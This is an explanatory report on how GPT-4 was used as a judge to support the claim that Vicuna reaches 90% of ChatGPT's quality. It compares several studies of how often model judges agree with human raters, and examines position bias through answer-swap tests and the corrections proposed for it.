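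LLaMA's average score moved in the same direction, from 6.6 when compared with Alpaca to 6.4 when compared with Vicuna. Its answer appeared first in the prompt both times. Alpaca's average fell from 7.6 against LLaMA to 7.3 against Vicuna, but its answer also moved from second to first in the prompt, so the change of opponent may not be the only reason.

A score from a side-by-side comparison depends partly on the other answer, so scores from different pairings should not be mixed, even though they are all out of 10. Vicuna's total of 704 against Alpaca is higher than ChatGPT's total of 693 against Vicuna, and dividing the first by the second would give Vicuna 102% of ChatGPT's quality. LMSYS avoided this mistake by using two totals from the same pairing.

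Ratios within a pairing may be steadier than the scores. When GPT-4 compared LLaMA and Alpaca directly, LLaMA's average was 87% of Alpaca's. Comparing each of them with Vicuna gives nearly the same ratio. LLaMA had 74% of Vicuna's total and Alpaca had 83%, which puts LLaMA at 89% of Alpaca. This is only one check on three chatbots, but it suggests that GPT-4 tended to shift both scores in a pair together. Even if the ratios are steady, the problem with the zero point still affects all of them.

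Ranking many chatbots is also awkward when each score depends on the opponent. Five chatbots form ten pairs, and LMSYS's table covers only the four that include Vicuna. It has no direct comparison of ChatGPT and Bard, so ChatGPT's place above Bard rests on how each did against Vicuna. In *Chatbot Arena*, the May 2023 post that launched its voting site, LMSYS acknowledged that its GPT-4 pipeline offered no "scalable and incremental ratings". Grading each answer alone, as in MT-bench, removes the opponent from the prompt. Switching to a newer judge model leaves the opponent there, so anyone who uses side-by-side scores today still has to check for this effect.

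### What happened to the asterisk

LMSYS presented the 90% as tentative. Besides the asterisk and the "fun and non-scientific" note, its post calls the method "not yet a rigorous or mature approach" because language models are prone to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as facts. The results page also had a playful heading, "Who's GPT-4's favorite?"

The team was more confident about GPT-4's consistency. The post calls GPT-4's rankings "highly consistent" and its scores "relatively consistent", but it does not report a test in which GPT-4 scored the same pairs twice. The post also put its percentage in the title and its warning in a footnote, so the percentage was bound to be repeated more often.

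Some early press coverage was careful. The AI news site The Decoder ran the headline "GPT-4 likes this chatbot almost as much as ChatGPT", which makes clear that GPT-4 was the judge, and its article mentions twice that the method was non-scientific. But in a copy of the project's own README file on Hugging Face, the news item about Vicuna's release gives the blog post's title as "90% ChatGPT Quality", without the asterisk. The *Vicuna 13B* entry in LLM Reference, an online directory of models, cites "early evaluations" for the claim that Vicuna achieves over 90% of the "effectiveness" of ChatGPT and Bard, and doesn't mention that the method was non-scientific.

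## Comparing GPT-4's verdicts with human verdicts

The blog post announcing Vicuna did not compare GPT-4's scores with human ones. Two months later, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues wrote in *QLoRA* (2023) that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet shown that GPT-4's ratings of chatbots correlated with human judgments. Their study and three others soon tested this. The results look contradictory at first, because GPT-4 matched human verdicts 85% of the time in one study and 53% in another.

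### Graduate students and Arena users

The higher figure comes from a study by Zheng and colleagues, which used MT-bench rather than the Vicuna questions. Six chatbots answered its 80 two-turn questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1 and the 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, Alpaca and LLaMA. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students from more than ten universities, compared answers from two unnamed chatbots at a time and voted after each turn. Each person judged at least 20 randomly chosen questions, which produced about 3,000 votes in total. They were given nearly the same instructions as GPT-4, but were also told to use the tie button "sparsely".

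GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order. The team recorded a win only if GPT-4 preferred the same answer both times, and otherwise counted the result as a tie. The numbers in brackets are how many votes or pairs of votes each percentage is based on.

| Votes compared | GPT-4 and a human | Two humans | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn, ties kept | 66% (1,343) | 63% (721) | 33% |
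| First turn, ties dropped | 85% (859) | 81% (479) | 50% |
| Second turn, ties kept | 66% (1,325) | 67% (707) | 33% |
| Second turn, ties dropped | 85% (864) | 82% (474) | 50% |

The paper's abstract reports that GPT-4 reaches "over 80% agreement" with humans, but that figure excludes ties, which leaves out about a third of the votes. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with a human about two thirds of the time, roughly as often as two humans agreed with each other.

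The team also had GPT-4 judge about 3,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where the raters were ordinary users at 2,114 IP addresses. GPT-4 agreed with the user 64% of the time when ties were included and 87% when they were excluded. There is no rate of agreement between humans to compare with these figures, because each conversation was rated only by the user who had it.

The Arena data also show that the agreement rate without ties reveals little about a judge, because a judge can score well by failing to reach a clear verdict on difficult comparisons. GPT-3.5 reached 83% and Claude 84%, almost as high as GPT-4, but these rates exclude about half of their comparisons as ties, compared with 37% of GPT-4's. With ties included, GPT-3.5 fell to 54% and Claude to 53%, ten points or more below GPT-4.

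### Two studies on the Vicuna questions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, tested GPT-4 on the Vicuna benchmark, using the comparison behind the 90% claim, ChatGPT against Vicuna-13B. Three of the researchers independently marked each of the 80 questions as a win, a tie or a loss for Vicuna. They saw the answers in random order, applied the same four criteria as GPT-4 and spent about three minutes on each question. The majority opinion became the reference verdict.

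With the original prompt, in which the scores come before the explanation, GPT-4 matched the reference on 52.7% of the questions, with a kappa of 0.24. The three annotators matched it on 68.8%, 76.3% and 70.0%, an average of 71.7%, with a kappa of 0.54. ChatGPT as a judge matched it on 44.4%, with a kappa of 0.06, barely better than chance. Changing the prompt and averaging the scores over both orders of the answers raised GPT-4's agreement to 62.5%.

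Three annotators from one research team are a small and rather uniform group, but Dettmers and colleagues got a very similar result from different people. They compared their own family of chatbots, Guanaco, with the best available ones on the Vicuna questions. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, voted on each pair of answers, and GPT-4 picked a winner or declared a tie for the same pairs. On single questions, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the workers with a kappa of 0.25. The workers agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.42, and they agreed less when two strong chatbots competed.

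Dettmers and colleagues also turned both sets of votes into Elo ratings. In Elo, a rating system from chess, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

| Chatbot | Rating from humans (rank) | Rating from GPT-4 (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1176 (1) | 1348 (1) |
| Guanaco-65B | 1023 (2) | 1022 (2) |
| Guanaco-7B | 1010 (3) | 879 (8) |
| Guanaco-33B | 1009 (4) | 992 (3) |
| Vicuna-13B | 984 (5) | 974 (4) |
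| Guanaco-13B | 975 (6) | 913 (6) |
| ChatGPT | 916 (7) | 966 (5) |
| Bard | 909 (8) | 902 (7) |

They measured how well the two rankings matched using Kendall's tau, which is the share of chatbot pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1. They reported 0.43, the value for the seven chatbots other than GPT-4. With GPT-4 included, as in the table, it is 0.57.

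Most of the mismatch comes from Guanaco-7B, which the human raters put third and GPT-4 put last. Without it, the rankings of the remaining seven chatbots differ only in the order of ChatGPT and Guanaco-13B, and tau rises to 0.90.

GPT-4 may have been right about Guanaco-7B. The Guanaco models differ mainly in size, and GPT-4 ranked them from largest to smallest, as one would expect. The human raters put Guanaco-7B, the smallest, level with a model almost five times its size and above the 13-billion-parameter version. Their ratings for second to sixth place also lie within 48 points, so the chatbot in second place would beat the one in sixth only about 57% of the time. With ratings this close, a few careless votes could change the order.

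### Single answers and averages

GPT-4 thus did better at ranking chatbots than at judging single answers. Stanford CRFM's HELM Instruct, from February 2024, provides the clearest evidence of this difference. Four chatbots answered seven sets of questions, including the Vicuna set. The raters were GPT-4, Claude v1.3, 16 Mechanical Turk workers whom the team had selected with a test, and workers from the data-labelling company Scale. They scored one answer at a time from 1 to 5, separately for helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. Each group of workers rated every answer twice.

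Stanford CRFM used correlation coefficients to measure how closely GPT-4's verdicts matched human verdicts. A coefficient of 1 means that two raters' scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

| Correlation of GPT-4's scores with those of | Single answers | Averages per question set |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Scale workers | 0.56 | 0.90 |

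Claude's scores for single answers correlated less strongly with the human scores, at 0.50 and 0.48. Stanford NLP lists 16 sets of ratings for the Vicuna questions, one for each combination of chatbot and rater, but the published correlations combine all seven question sets. They are therefore weaker evidence about the Vicuna questions than the two studies above.

The two judge models came closest to the human raters on harmlessness and completeness, and were furthest from them on understandability and conciseness. They gave most answers full marks for understandability, while people were more critical, and they marked answers down for wordiness more than people did. Their strictness about wordiness is a little surprising, given the concern that judge models reward length, but here the raters had to score conciseness separately.

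A judge's average verdicts match people's better than its verdicts on single questions do, because random errors partly cancel. Suppose people prefer chatbot A's answer to chatbot B's on 60% of questions, and a judge picks the answer people prefer 70% of the time, whichever chatbot wrote it. The judge then prefers A on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of questions. It is wrong on 30% of questions but still ranks A first, though with a smaller lead. This only works if the errors do not favour one chatbot. If the judge tends to pick longer answers and A writes longer ones, adding questions will not remove the error.

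### Why 85% and 53% can both be true

The two figures come from different ways of counting, and from different chatbots.

Wang and colleagues kept ties, so their 53% is comparable to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found with ties, not to the 85% they found without them. The different treatment of ties accounts for 19 of the 32 percentage points between 53% and 85%.

The way the two studies handled answer order probably explains some of the remaining difference. GPT-4's verdict on ChatGPT and Vicuna changed on 46% of the questions when the answers swapped places. Zheng and colleagues counted such cases as ties and left them out of the 85%. When Wang and colleagues tested the original prompt, they had GPT-4 judge each pair in one randomly chosen order, so its verdict on the 46% depended on which answer came first.

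The studies also differed in how evenly matched their chatbots were. Zheng and colleagues used 15 pairs, some of them very unequal, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA, while Wang and colleagues used a single, fairly close pair. In Zheng and colleagues' study, GPT-4's agreement with humans, excluding ties, rose from about 70% for the closest pairs to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones.

Finally, the figures have different chance levels, because a judge that guesses will match the human verdict half the time when there are two possible verdicts, but less often when there are three. Kappa adjusts for this. For the 85%, it is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. For Wang and colleagues' 52.7%, the published kappa is 0.24, which implies a chance level of about 38%, since (0.527 − 0.378) / (1 − 0.378) = 0.24.

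| Comparison | Agreement | Chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, ties dropped | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Zheng and colleagues, ties dropped, closest pairs | 70% | 50% | 0.40 |
| Zheng and colleagues, ties kept | 66% | 33% | 0.49 |
| Wang and colleagues, ties kept | 52.7% | 38% | 0.24 |

The two headline figures still differ after the correction for chance. For the same judge and the same raters, the corrected figure is 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them. The formula accounts for guessing being easier without ties, but it cannot account for the loss of the hardest comparisons. Even 0.70 is probably too high, because the formula assumes that guessing is right 50% of the time, and always picking the stronger chatbot would do better than that on unequal pairs.

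GPT-4 could reliably tell a tuned chatbot from a base model, and the 85% agreement figure is a fair guide to comparisons of that kind. But the claim that Vicuna had 90% of ChatGPT's quality came from comparing two chatbots that were close in quality. For such pairs, GPT-4's verdict on a single question was a weak predictor of which answer people preferred.

### Was GPT-4 as good as a human judge?

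Zheng and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 agreed with humans as well as humans agreed with each other. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with humans 85% of the time and humans agreed with each other 81% of the time, but this comparison favours GPT-4 in two ways. GPT-4 judged every pair twice and in effect abstained when its verdicts conflicted, while the human raters judged once and were told to avoid ties. GPT-4 could also raise its agreement rate by siding with the majority, which the raters could not all do when they disagreed with each other. With ties included, GPT-4 led by three percentage points on the first turn and trailed by one on the second.

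The same study has another comparison that appears to favour the humans. Leaving out ties, a human rater agreed with the majority of human raters 90% of the time on the first turn, and GPT-4 agreed with that majority only 85% of the time. But the rater's own vote is part of the majority. If only two people vote and they agree, both match the majority. If they disagree, the scoring rule gives each of them half a point. So if two raters agree with probability p, a rater's agreement with the "majority" is

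p + (1 − p) / 2 = (1 + p) / 2

The same formula holds for three voters choosing between two options. It gives 90.5% for p = 81% and 91% for the second turn's 82%, close to the reported 90% and 91%. The human advantage therefore comes almost entirely from the counting method, and the 90% adds almost no information to the 81%.

Disagreement among human raters limits how often any judge can agree with them. A judge would do best by always giving the majority verdict, which would match about 90% of these votes without ties and 81% to 83% with them. GPT-4's agreement was close to this limit without ties, at 85%, but well below it with ties, at 66%.

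Wang and colleagues' comparison has the same problem more severely, because they measured each annotator against a majority of three that included the annotator. Three people voting win, tie or loss at random would each match their own majority 63% of the time on average, while an outside judge guessing at random would match it 33% of the time. The annotators' 71.7% is only about 9 percentage points above what random voting would produce.

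The published percentages also give a rough estimate of how often the annotators agreed with each other. They correspond to 55, 61 and 56 matches out of 80, or 172 in total. A unanimous question contributes three matches, a two-to-one split two, and a question with three different votes one. If no question received three different votes, 12 were unanimous and 68 were split, so pairs of annotators agreed on 43% of the questions on average. With the largest number of three-way disagreements that fits the total, the average would be 58%.

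GPT-4's 53% falls inside that range. A fourth annotator would probably have matched the majority somewhat more often than two annotators matched each other, so GPT-4 may still have been worse than a human. But the gap between 72% and 53% exaggerates any difference, and the published figures are not enough to show whether there was one.

Disagreement of this size suggests that for many questions neither answer is clearly better. Dettmers and colleagues noticed this when they compared answers from ChatGPT and Guanaco-65B themselves and in many cases could not agree on which was better. Low agreement with human votes can therefore mean that the judge is poor, the raters were careless or the answers were about equally good. High agreement does not prove that the judge is right, because a judge and a rater can both miss the same factual mistake. Zheng and colleagues counted their raters as experts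 because they were graduate students, whether or not they knew the subject of each question.

### What happened when raters saw GPT-4's opposing verdict

When a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's explanation and asked whether it was reasonable and whether they wanted to change their vote. Raters found the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases, made up of 34% in which they were willing to change their vote and 41% in which they kept it. They called the explanation wrong in the other 25%.

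Zheng and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4 can help people judge better. Some raters must have missed something, such as an instruction that one of the answers ignored, and a written explanation can point that out well. But a fluent argument can also persuade people who were right the first time. The raters saw an argument only when GPT-4 disagreed with them, and it always supported GPT-4's verdict. To tell whether raters were corrected or merely persuaded, the team would have needed a comparison group, such as raters who read an equally fluent argument for the worse answer. Without one, the 34% figure shows that many votes were not firmly held, but it doesn't show that the new votes were better.

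The 41% figure is perhaps more informative. In those cases a rater thought a reasonable person could prefer the other answer, which fits the evidence that many comparisons have no clear winner.

This step could also have raised the main result, the 85% agreement. Zheng and colleagues do not say whether they calculated agreement from the votes before or after the raters saw GPT-4's explanation. If they used the later votes, and each change removed a disagreement, the original disagreement would have been about 0.15 / 0.66 = 23%, and the original agreement about 77%.

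### How newer judges compare with people

If human disagreement limits how often a judge model can match human verdicts, better models should improve little on questions where people disagree and more where they agree. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) found roughly this pattern in *REIFE*, which tested 38 language models as judges with the same simple prompt. On 200 comparisons from MT-bench, where human agreement was 81%, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 matched the human label 81.5% of the time. The best of the 38, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, reached 82.5%, and OpenAI's newer GPT-4o reached 79.8%. A different prompt raised GPT-4o to 84%. On a set of deliberately misleading answers, where people agreed 95% of the time, OpenAI's o1-mini beat the older GPT-4 by nine points.

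*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a fairer way to compare a model judge with human raters. The test leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the model or that rater better matches the remaining raters, so no one's vote is counted twice. Because a model is much cheaper than an expert, it can do somewhat worse and still pass, but it must do well enough against at least half of the raters.

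Calderon and colleagues applied their test of whether a model can replace a human annotator to 120 comparisons from MT-bench, with votes from three experts. None of the six judge models passed, including GPT-4o, which matched the majority 68% of the time. The votes therefore did not justify replacing an expert with a model, but they do not show that the models were worse than the experts. Two experts agreed on only 66% of the comparisons, and most comparisons had only about two votes, so there was usually only one other vote to compare with. Calderon and colleagues caution that a model is unlikely to pass when the human raters disagree this much.

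Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, tested newer judges with a different method. They replaced one of three human votes on each item with the model's vote and checked whether the panel's agreement fell by more than a small margin. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35%, and in 47% when each judge used its best prompt.

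MultiPref, one of the datasets, is the closest to the Vicuna benchmark because it consists of human preferences between model responses. The human panel's alpha was only 0.28. Replacing one person with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24. So the best current judges can match the preferences people share at least as well as another rater from the same pool, but people's preferences overlap little. Omar and colleagues recommend against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, and most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that level.

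Agreement is much higher when the judge has a precise standard to apply:

- In *MKA* (2026), a judge that checked professional work against a list of objective requirements agreed with human raters 96.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.91. The humans agreed with each other 99.8% of the time.
- In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol graded whether answers had recalled facts completely, and matched three graduate annotators on 90% to 93% of them.
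- In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the judge decided whether a response broke a given rule. It agreed with people 86.7% of the time, against 88.9% for two people.

These judges are far stronger than the GPT-4 of 2023, but the tasks are also easier to agree on, so the figures are not evidence of progress on the kind of question in the Vicuna benchmark.

Some recent comparisons have the same statistical problems as those from 2023. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three current judges matched the human consensus on 96% to 98% of decisions about whether a legal argument contained a given step. The human annotators agreed with each other on 97%, but their kappa was 0.14 because one verdict was so common.

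Comparing a judge with several people's combined verdict also still causes confusion. *SteuerLLM* (2026) tested an automated grader on German tax law. Three human graders with a background in the subject all agreed on only 3 of 20 statements, yet the automated grader's scores closely followed the average human score, with a Kendall's tau of 0.72. An average is less noisy than any one person's score, so a judge can track it well even when the experts disagree. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) found higher agreement between its judges and the human majority than between pairs of humans, so it warned against treating the two figures as equivalent.

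Model judges still fall short of experts on some open-ended professional work. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers work tasks from many occupations, and experts from the relevant occupation took over an hour on average to compare the results. These experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. A grading model trained to imitate them came fairly close, agreeing with them 66% of the time.

The results in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) are less encouraging. Clinical specialists compared AI systems' answers to questions from medical practice, and three current models judged the same pairs. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which system was best, but not about the order of the others. Kendall's tau between the models' rankings and the specialists' averaged 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20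 for GPT-5.5, which tended to favour its own answers. The models also reported larger differences between the systems than the specialists did. Combining several judges did not help, giving a tau of −0.07.

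## Experiments that swap the order of the answers

A swap test checks a judge for position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because of its place in the prompt. The evaluator sends the judge a question with answer A first and answer B second, then sends it again with the answers in the opposite order. A judge that goes by quality alone should prefer the same answer both times. Because the test compares the judge only with itself, it avoids a problem with comparing GPT-4 to human raters, which is that a disagreement alone does not show which side is wrong.

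Wang and colleagues ran this test on the Vicuna benchmark in 2023 and summarized the results as a conflict rate:

conflict rate = questions on which the verdict changes after the swap / all questions

The verdict is a win, a tie or a loss for a particular chatbot. A judge that picks "Assistant 1" in both orders has changed its verdict, because a different chatbot was Assistant 1 each time.

### Vicuna against ChatGPT and Alpaca

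The team used the original scoring prompt and set the temperature to 0 to keep random variation to a minimum.

| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna's win rate in first place | Vicuna's win rate in second place | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 (46.3%) |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 4 of 80 (5.0%) |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 (82.5%) |
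| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 42 of 80 (52.5%) |

With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 41 questions when its answer came first and on 19 when it came second. Someone who tested only one order could have reported that Vicuna won more than half the questions, or fewer than a quarter. ChatGPT, as the judge, favored the second answer, and much more strongly. It preferred Vicuna's answer to its own on 2 questions when Vicuna's came first and on 66 when it came second.

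A judge whose verdicts vary at random also produces conflicts, so the conflict rate alone does not prove position bias, and the direction of the changes matters too. Against Alpaca, GPT-4 changed four verdicts, but the changes cancelled out and Vicuna won 74 questions in each order. Against ChatGPT, Vicuna won 22 fewer questions when its answer came second than when it came first, a difference that random changes would be very unlikely to produce.

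The size of the quality gap explains much of the difference between the two opponents. GPT-4's verdicts depended heavily on the order when its two scores were within a point of each other, but were fairly stable when the scores were at least three points apart. In LMSYS's original test, ChatGPT and Vicuna averaged 8.7 and 8.0, so many of their scores were probably close enough for the order to matter.

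### Which way the original result leaned

LMSYS had used only one order. Vicuna's answer probably came second every time, as the names of the review files suggest. A copy of the review script on Hugging Face is consistent with this, since it shows the judge the two answers in the same order as it records them.

The swap results support this reading. LMSYS reported that GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer better than or equal to ChatGPT's on 36 questions. In Wang and colleagues' test, Vicuna won 41 questions when its answer came first, more than LMSYS's total of wins and ties. When its answer came second, it won 19, so 17 ties would bring the total to 36.

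GPT-4 favoured the first answer, so the original comparison, which put ChatGPT's answer first, almost certainly leaned against Vicuna. The "90% of ChatGPT's quality" figure may therefore have been slightly too low, and position bias is no reason to think it was too high. If coming first was worth a quarter of a point per question, removing that bonus would lower ChatGPT's total from 693 to 673 and raise Vicuna's relative score from 92% to 95%. The quarter of a point is only an illustration, because Wang and colleagues published win rates, not total scores.

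The comparison with Bard was even closer. Bard's total was 8.5 points higher than Vicuna's, or about a tenth of a point per question, so a very small bonus for the answer shown first could have decided which chatbot scored higher. Vicuna's leads over LLaMA and Alpaca were too large for the order to matter much. LMSYS later gave the benchmark's failure to deal with position bias as one reason to stop using it.

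### Near-identical answers

Zheng and colleagues made the test harder by using pairs of similar answers. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 first-turn questions in MT-bench twice, then had three judge models compare each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on 65% of the questions, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. Most of the conflicts arose because the judge favoured whichever answer came first. GPT-4 favoured the first answer on 30% of the questions and the second on 5%, while Claude-v1 favoured the first on 75% and never the second.

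These figures exaggerate the problem for ordinary comparisons, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with other chatbots, its consistency rose with the difference in quality, from 68% against Claude-v1 to 74% against Vicuna-13B and 99% against LLaMA-13B. The judges also declared a tie whenever the two answers were identical, so their position bias appeared only when the answers differed.

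The 74% for Vicuna corresponds to a conflict rate of 26%, well below the 46% that Wang and colleagues found for nearly the same pairing. The prompts probably account for part of this. Zheng and colleagues asked for an explanation and then a verdict, whereas the Vicuna prompt asked for two scores and then an explanation. In the test with near-identical answers, asking GPT-4 for scores instead of a verdict lowered its consistency from 65% to 51%. MT-bench also has more questions with checkable answers, on which verdicts changed less often:

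| Category | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 86% | 4% | 10% |
| Coding | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| Extraction | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| Reasoning | 76% | 20% | 4% |
| Roleplay | 68% | 30% | 2% |
| Science and technology | 44% | 54% | 2% |
| Writing | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Humanities | 36% | 60% | 4% |

The Vicuna questions mostly resemble the lower half of this table, where the order has the most room to influence a verdict.

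High consistency on math does not mean that the verdicts were correct. The deciding difference between two math answers is often the final number, and a judge that settles on a number will choose the same answer in either order. If one chatbot says that 7 × 8 is 54, another says 56, and the judge also calculates 54, it will choose the wrong answer both times and have a conflict rate of zero. Zheng and colleagues warned that the judges were more confident on math and coding questions even though their verdicts could often be wrong.

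### One question in both orders

One of Zheng and colleagues' examples shows how a verdict can change without any obvious error. GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B each answer a question about business etiquette in Japan with a list of seven points. Both lists cover greetings, business cards, punctuality, gifts and dining. One also covers dress and learning a few Japanese phrases, while the other covers formal meetings and indirect communication.

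When the answer with the dress advice came first, GPT-4 preferred it, describing it as more detailed and noting that the other answer did not mention dress code or language. When the answers changed places, GPT-4 preferred the one with the advice on meetings, describing that one as more detailed and citing its points on titles, eye contact and communication styles. Both times, GPT-4 wrote that the first answer covered "a wider range of topics", although the two lists were the same length.

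Neither explanation contains made-up claims about the answer it favors. GPT-4 named strengths of the first answer and gaps in the second, but overlooked similar gaps in the first. Either explanation would probably convince someone who read it alone. The conflict is visible only to someone who sees both, and a tie seems the fairest result here.

### Corrections and their measured gains

Telling the judge to ignore the order of the answers is the simplest correction, but it hardly works. The Vicuna prompt already included this instruction. When Zheng and colleagues removed the warning about position bias and the request for an explanation from their own prompt, GPT-4's consistency fell only from 65% to 62.5%, a difference of two questions.

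Zheng and colleagues' main remedy was to judge both orders and count a conflict as a tie. This prevents position alone from producing a win, but it requires twice as many judgments and leaves fewer clear results. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of Vicuna and ChatGPT, it would turn all 37 conflicts into ties. Another remedy is to choose the order at random for each question. Over many questions, this gives neither chatbot an advantage from position, though individual verdicts remain unreliable.

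If GPT-4 grades each answer separately, the order of the answers can't affect the grades. In Zheng and colleagues' study, these single grades agreed with human votes on the first turn 85% of the time when ties were excluded, the same rate as GPT-4's pairwise verdicts. With ties included, the single grades agreed less often than the pairwise verdicts (60% against 66%), partly because two answers often received the same grade.

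Wang and colleagues tested a series of corrections on the Vicuna questions, using the majority verdict of their three annotators as the reference. The table shows each judge's agreement with that reference and the cost of using GPT-4.

| Method | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Cost with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first, then an explanation (original prompt) | 52.7% | 44.4% | $2.00 |
| Explanation first, then scores | 56.5% | 52.6% | $2.00 |
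| Explanation first, average of three reviews | 58.7% | 53.2% | $3.19 |
| Explanation first, average of six reviews | 60.9% | 55.6% | $6.38 |
| Explanation first, three reviews in each order | 62.5% | 58.7% | $6.38 |
| The same, with human verdicts on 20% of questions | 73.8% | 71.3% | $23.10 |

Asking for the explanation before the scores raised GPT-4's accuracy by about four percentage points and ChatGPT's by eight, at no extra cost. Taking several such reviews per question helped further, though in a separate test with ChatGPT the benefit levelled off after about three. With three of these reviews per question, ChatGPT's conflict rate fell from 82.5% to 35%. At a temperature of 0.2 the reviews were too similar to add much, and at 1.4 they were worse.

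To balance the order, Wang and colleagues took k reviews with an answer in first place and k with it in second place, and averaged its scores:

final score = (sum of k scores in first place + sum of k scores in second place) / 2k

The fairest way to measure the effect of balancing the order is to compare six reviews in one order with three in each order, since both use six reviews. Balancing raised GPT-4's agreement by only 1.6 points, or about one question in 80. But the figure for six reviews in one order is an average over 100 random choices of order, which had already removed any overall advantage that position gave either chatbot. Balancing helps much more when an evaluator would otherwise use one fixed order, as LMSYS did. In the swap test, Vicuna's win rate against ChatGPT is 37.5% when averaged over both orders, compared with 23.8% when its answer is always shown second.

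The last row of the table uses disagreement among the six reviews to decide which questions need a human. Wang and colleagues measured it by entropy:

entropy = −Σ p log p, added up over win, tie and loss

Here p is the share of the six reviews with each verdict. Six wins give an entropy of 0, three wins and three losses give 0.69, and two of each verdict give 1.10. Using both orders matters here too, because a judge that always chose the first answer would look certain if all six reviews used the same order, but would split three to three if half of them reversed it.

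People then decided the 16 questions with the highest entropy, and agreement rose to 73.8%, slightly above the annotators' average of 71.7%. Some of this gain was guaranteed. The human verdicts were the majority opinion, which was also the reference, so all 16 counted as correct. If people had decided 16 random questions instead, agreement would have risen to about 70%.

The selection did find difficult questions, however. The published percentages imply that GPT-4's original verdicts matched the reference on 7 of the 16 selected questions (44%) and 43 of the other 64 (67%). Instability was a useful warning sign, but GPT-4's verdicts still differed from the reference on a third of the questions where they seemed most stable.

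Zheng and colleagues also raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5% by adding three sample judgments to the prompt, one in which A was better, one in which B was better and one tie. When GPT-4 still changed its verdict with the order of the answers, it no longer favoured the first one. But it agreed with human votes about as often as before, and the longer prompts cost four times as much.

### What averaging cannot repair

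Averaging the scores from both orders works best when coming first adds about the same amount to any answer's score. Suppose a judge would give two answers 8.2 and 8.0 on merit, but adds 0.5 to whichever comes first. The scores are 8.7 and 8.0 in one order and 8.2 and 8.5 in the other, so the winner changes. The averages, 8.45 and 8.25, recover the original difference of 0.2. Calling the conflict a tie would lose that difference. Some of the bias remains if some answers gain more than others from coming first, or if an answer already has a 10 and can't go higher.

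Balanced win rates can also make a poor judge look sound. When ChatGPT compared Vicuna's answers with its own, its verdicts depended almost entirely on the order. Vicuna's win rate was 2.5% in one order and 82.5% in the other, but the average of 42.5% is close to GPT-4's balanced 37.5%. On single questions, ChatGPT's agreement with people was barely better than chance. This weakness is obvious from its conflict rate of 82.5%, but not from the average.

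A swap test cannot detect errors that don't depend on the order of the answers, and averaging the scores from both orders does not remove them. A judge that overrates long answers will do so in both orders, and one that misses a false date may miss it both times.

### Possible causes

Zheng and colleagues suspected that position bias came from the training data or from the way these models process text, but tested neither explanation. The training data may contain more comparisons in which the first option wins. The models in these studies process a prompt from left to right, so they can use the first answer when processing the second, but not the reverse. They therefore process the two answers differently even if both are equally good.

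Reading from left to right can explain why the order matters, but not why a judge favours one position over the other. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, favoured the second answer in Wang and colleagues' test and the first in Zheng and colleagues'. In the latter study, adding three examples to the prompt shifted its preference to the second answer. The direction of the bias therefore seems to depend on the prompt and the answers as well as on the model.

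The assistants' labels can also contribute to position bias. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1's consistency rose from 24% to 56%, and it favoured the second answer more often than the first. Much of its apparent preference for the first answer was a preference for the name "Assistant A". GPT-4's results hardly changed.

### Position bias in newer judges

The strongest judge models have largely overcome the problem. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran a swap test with seven judge models on 439 questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer from a public dataset. They also sent every original prompt twice, so that they could separate position bias from ordinary inconsistency:

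excess = share of verdicts that change after a swap − share that change when the same prompt is repeated

Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, changed about 9% of its verdicts on these questions when it was given exactly the same prompt again. A conflict rate of 12% would exceed that baseline by only 3 percentage points.

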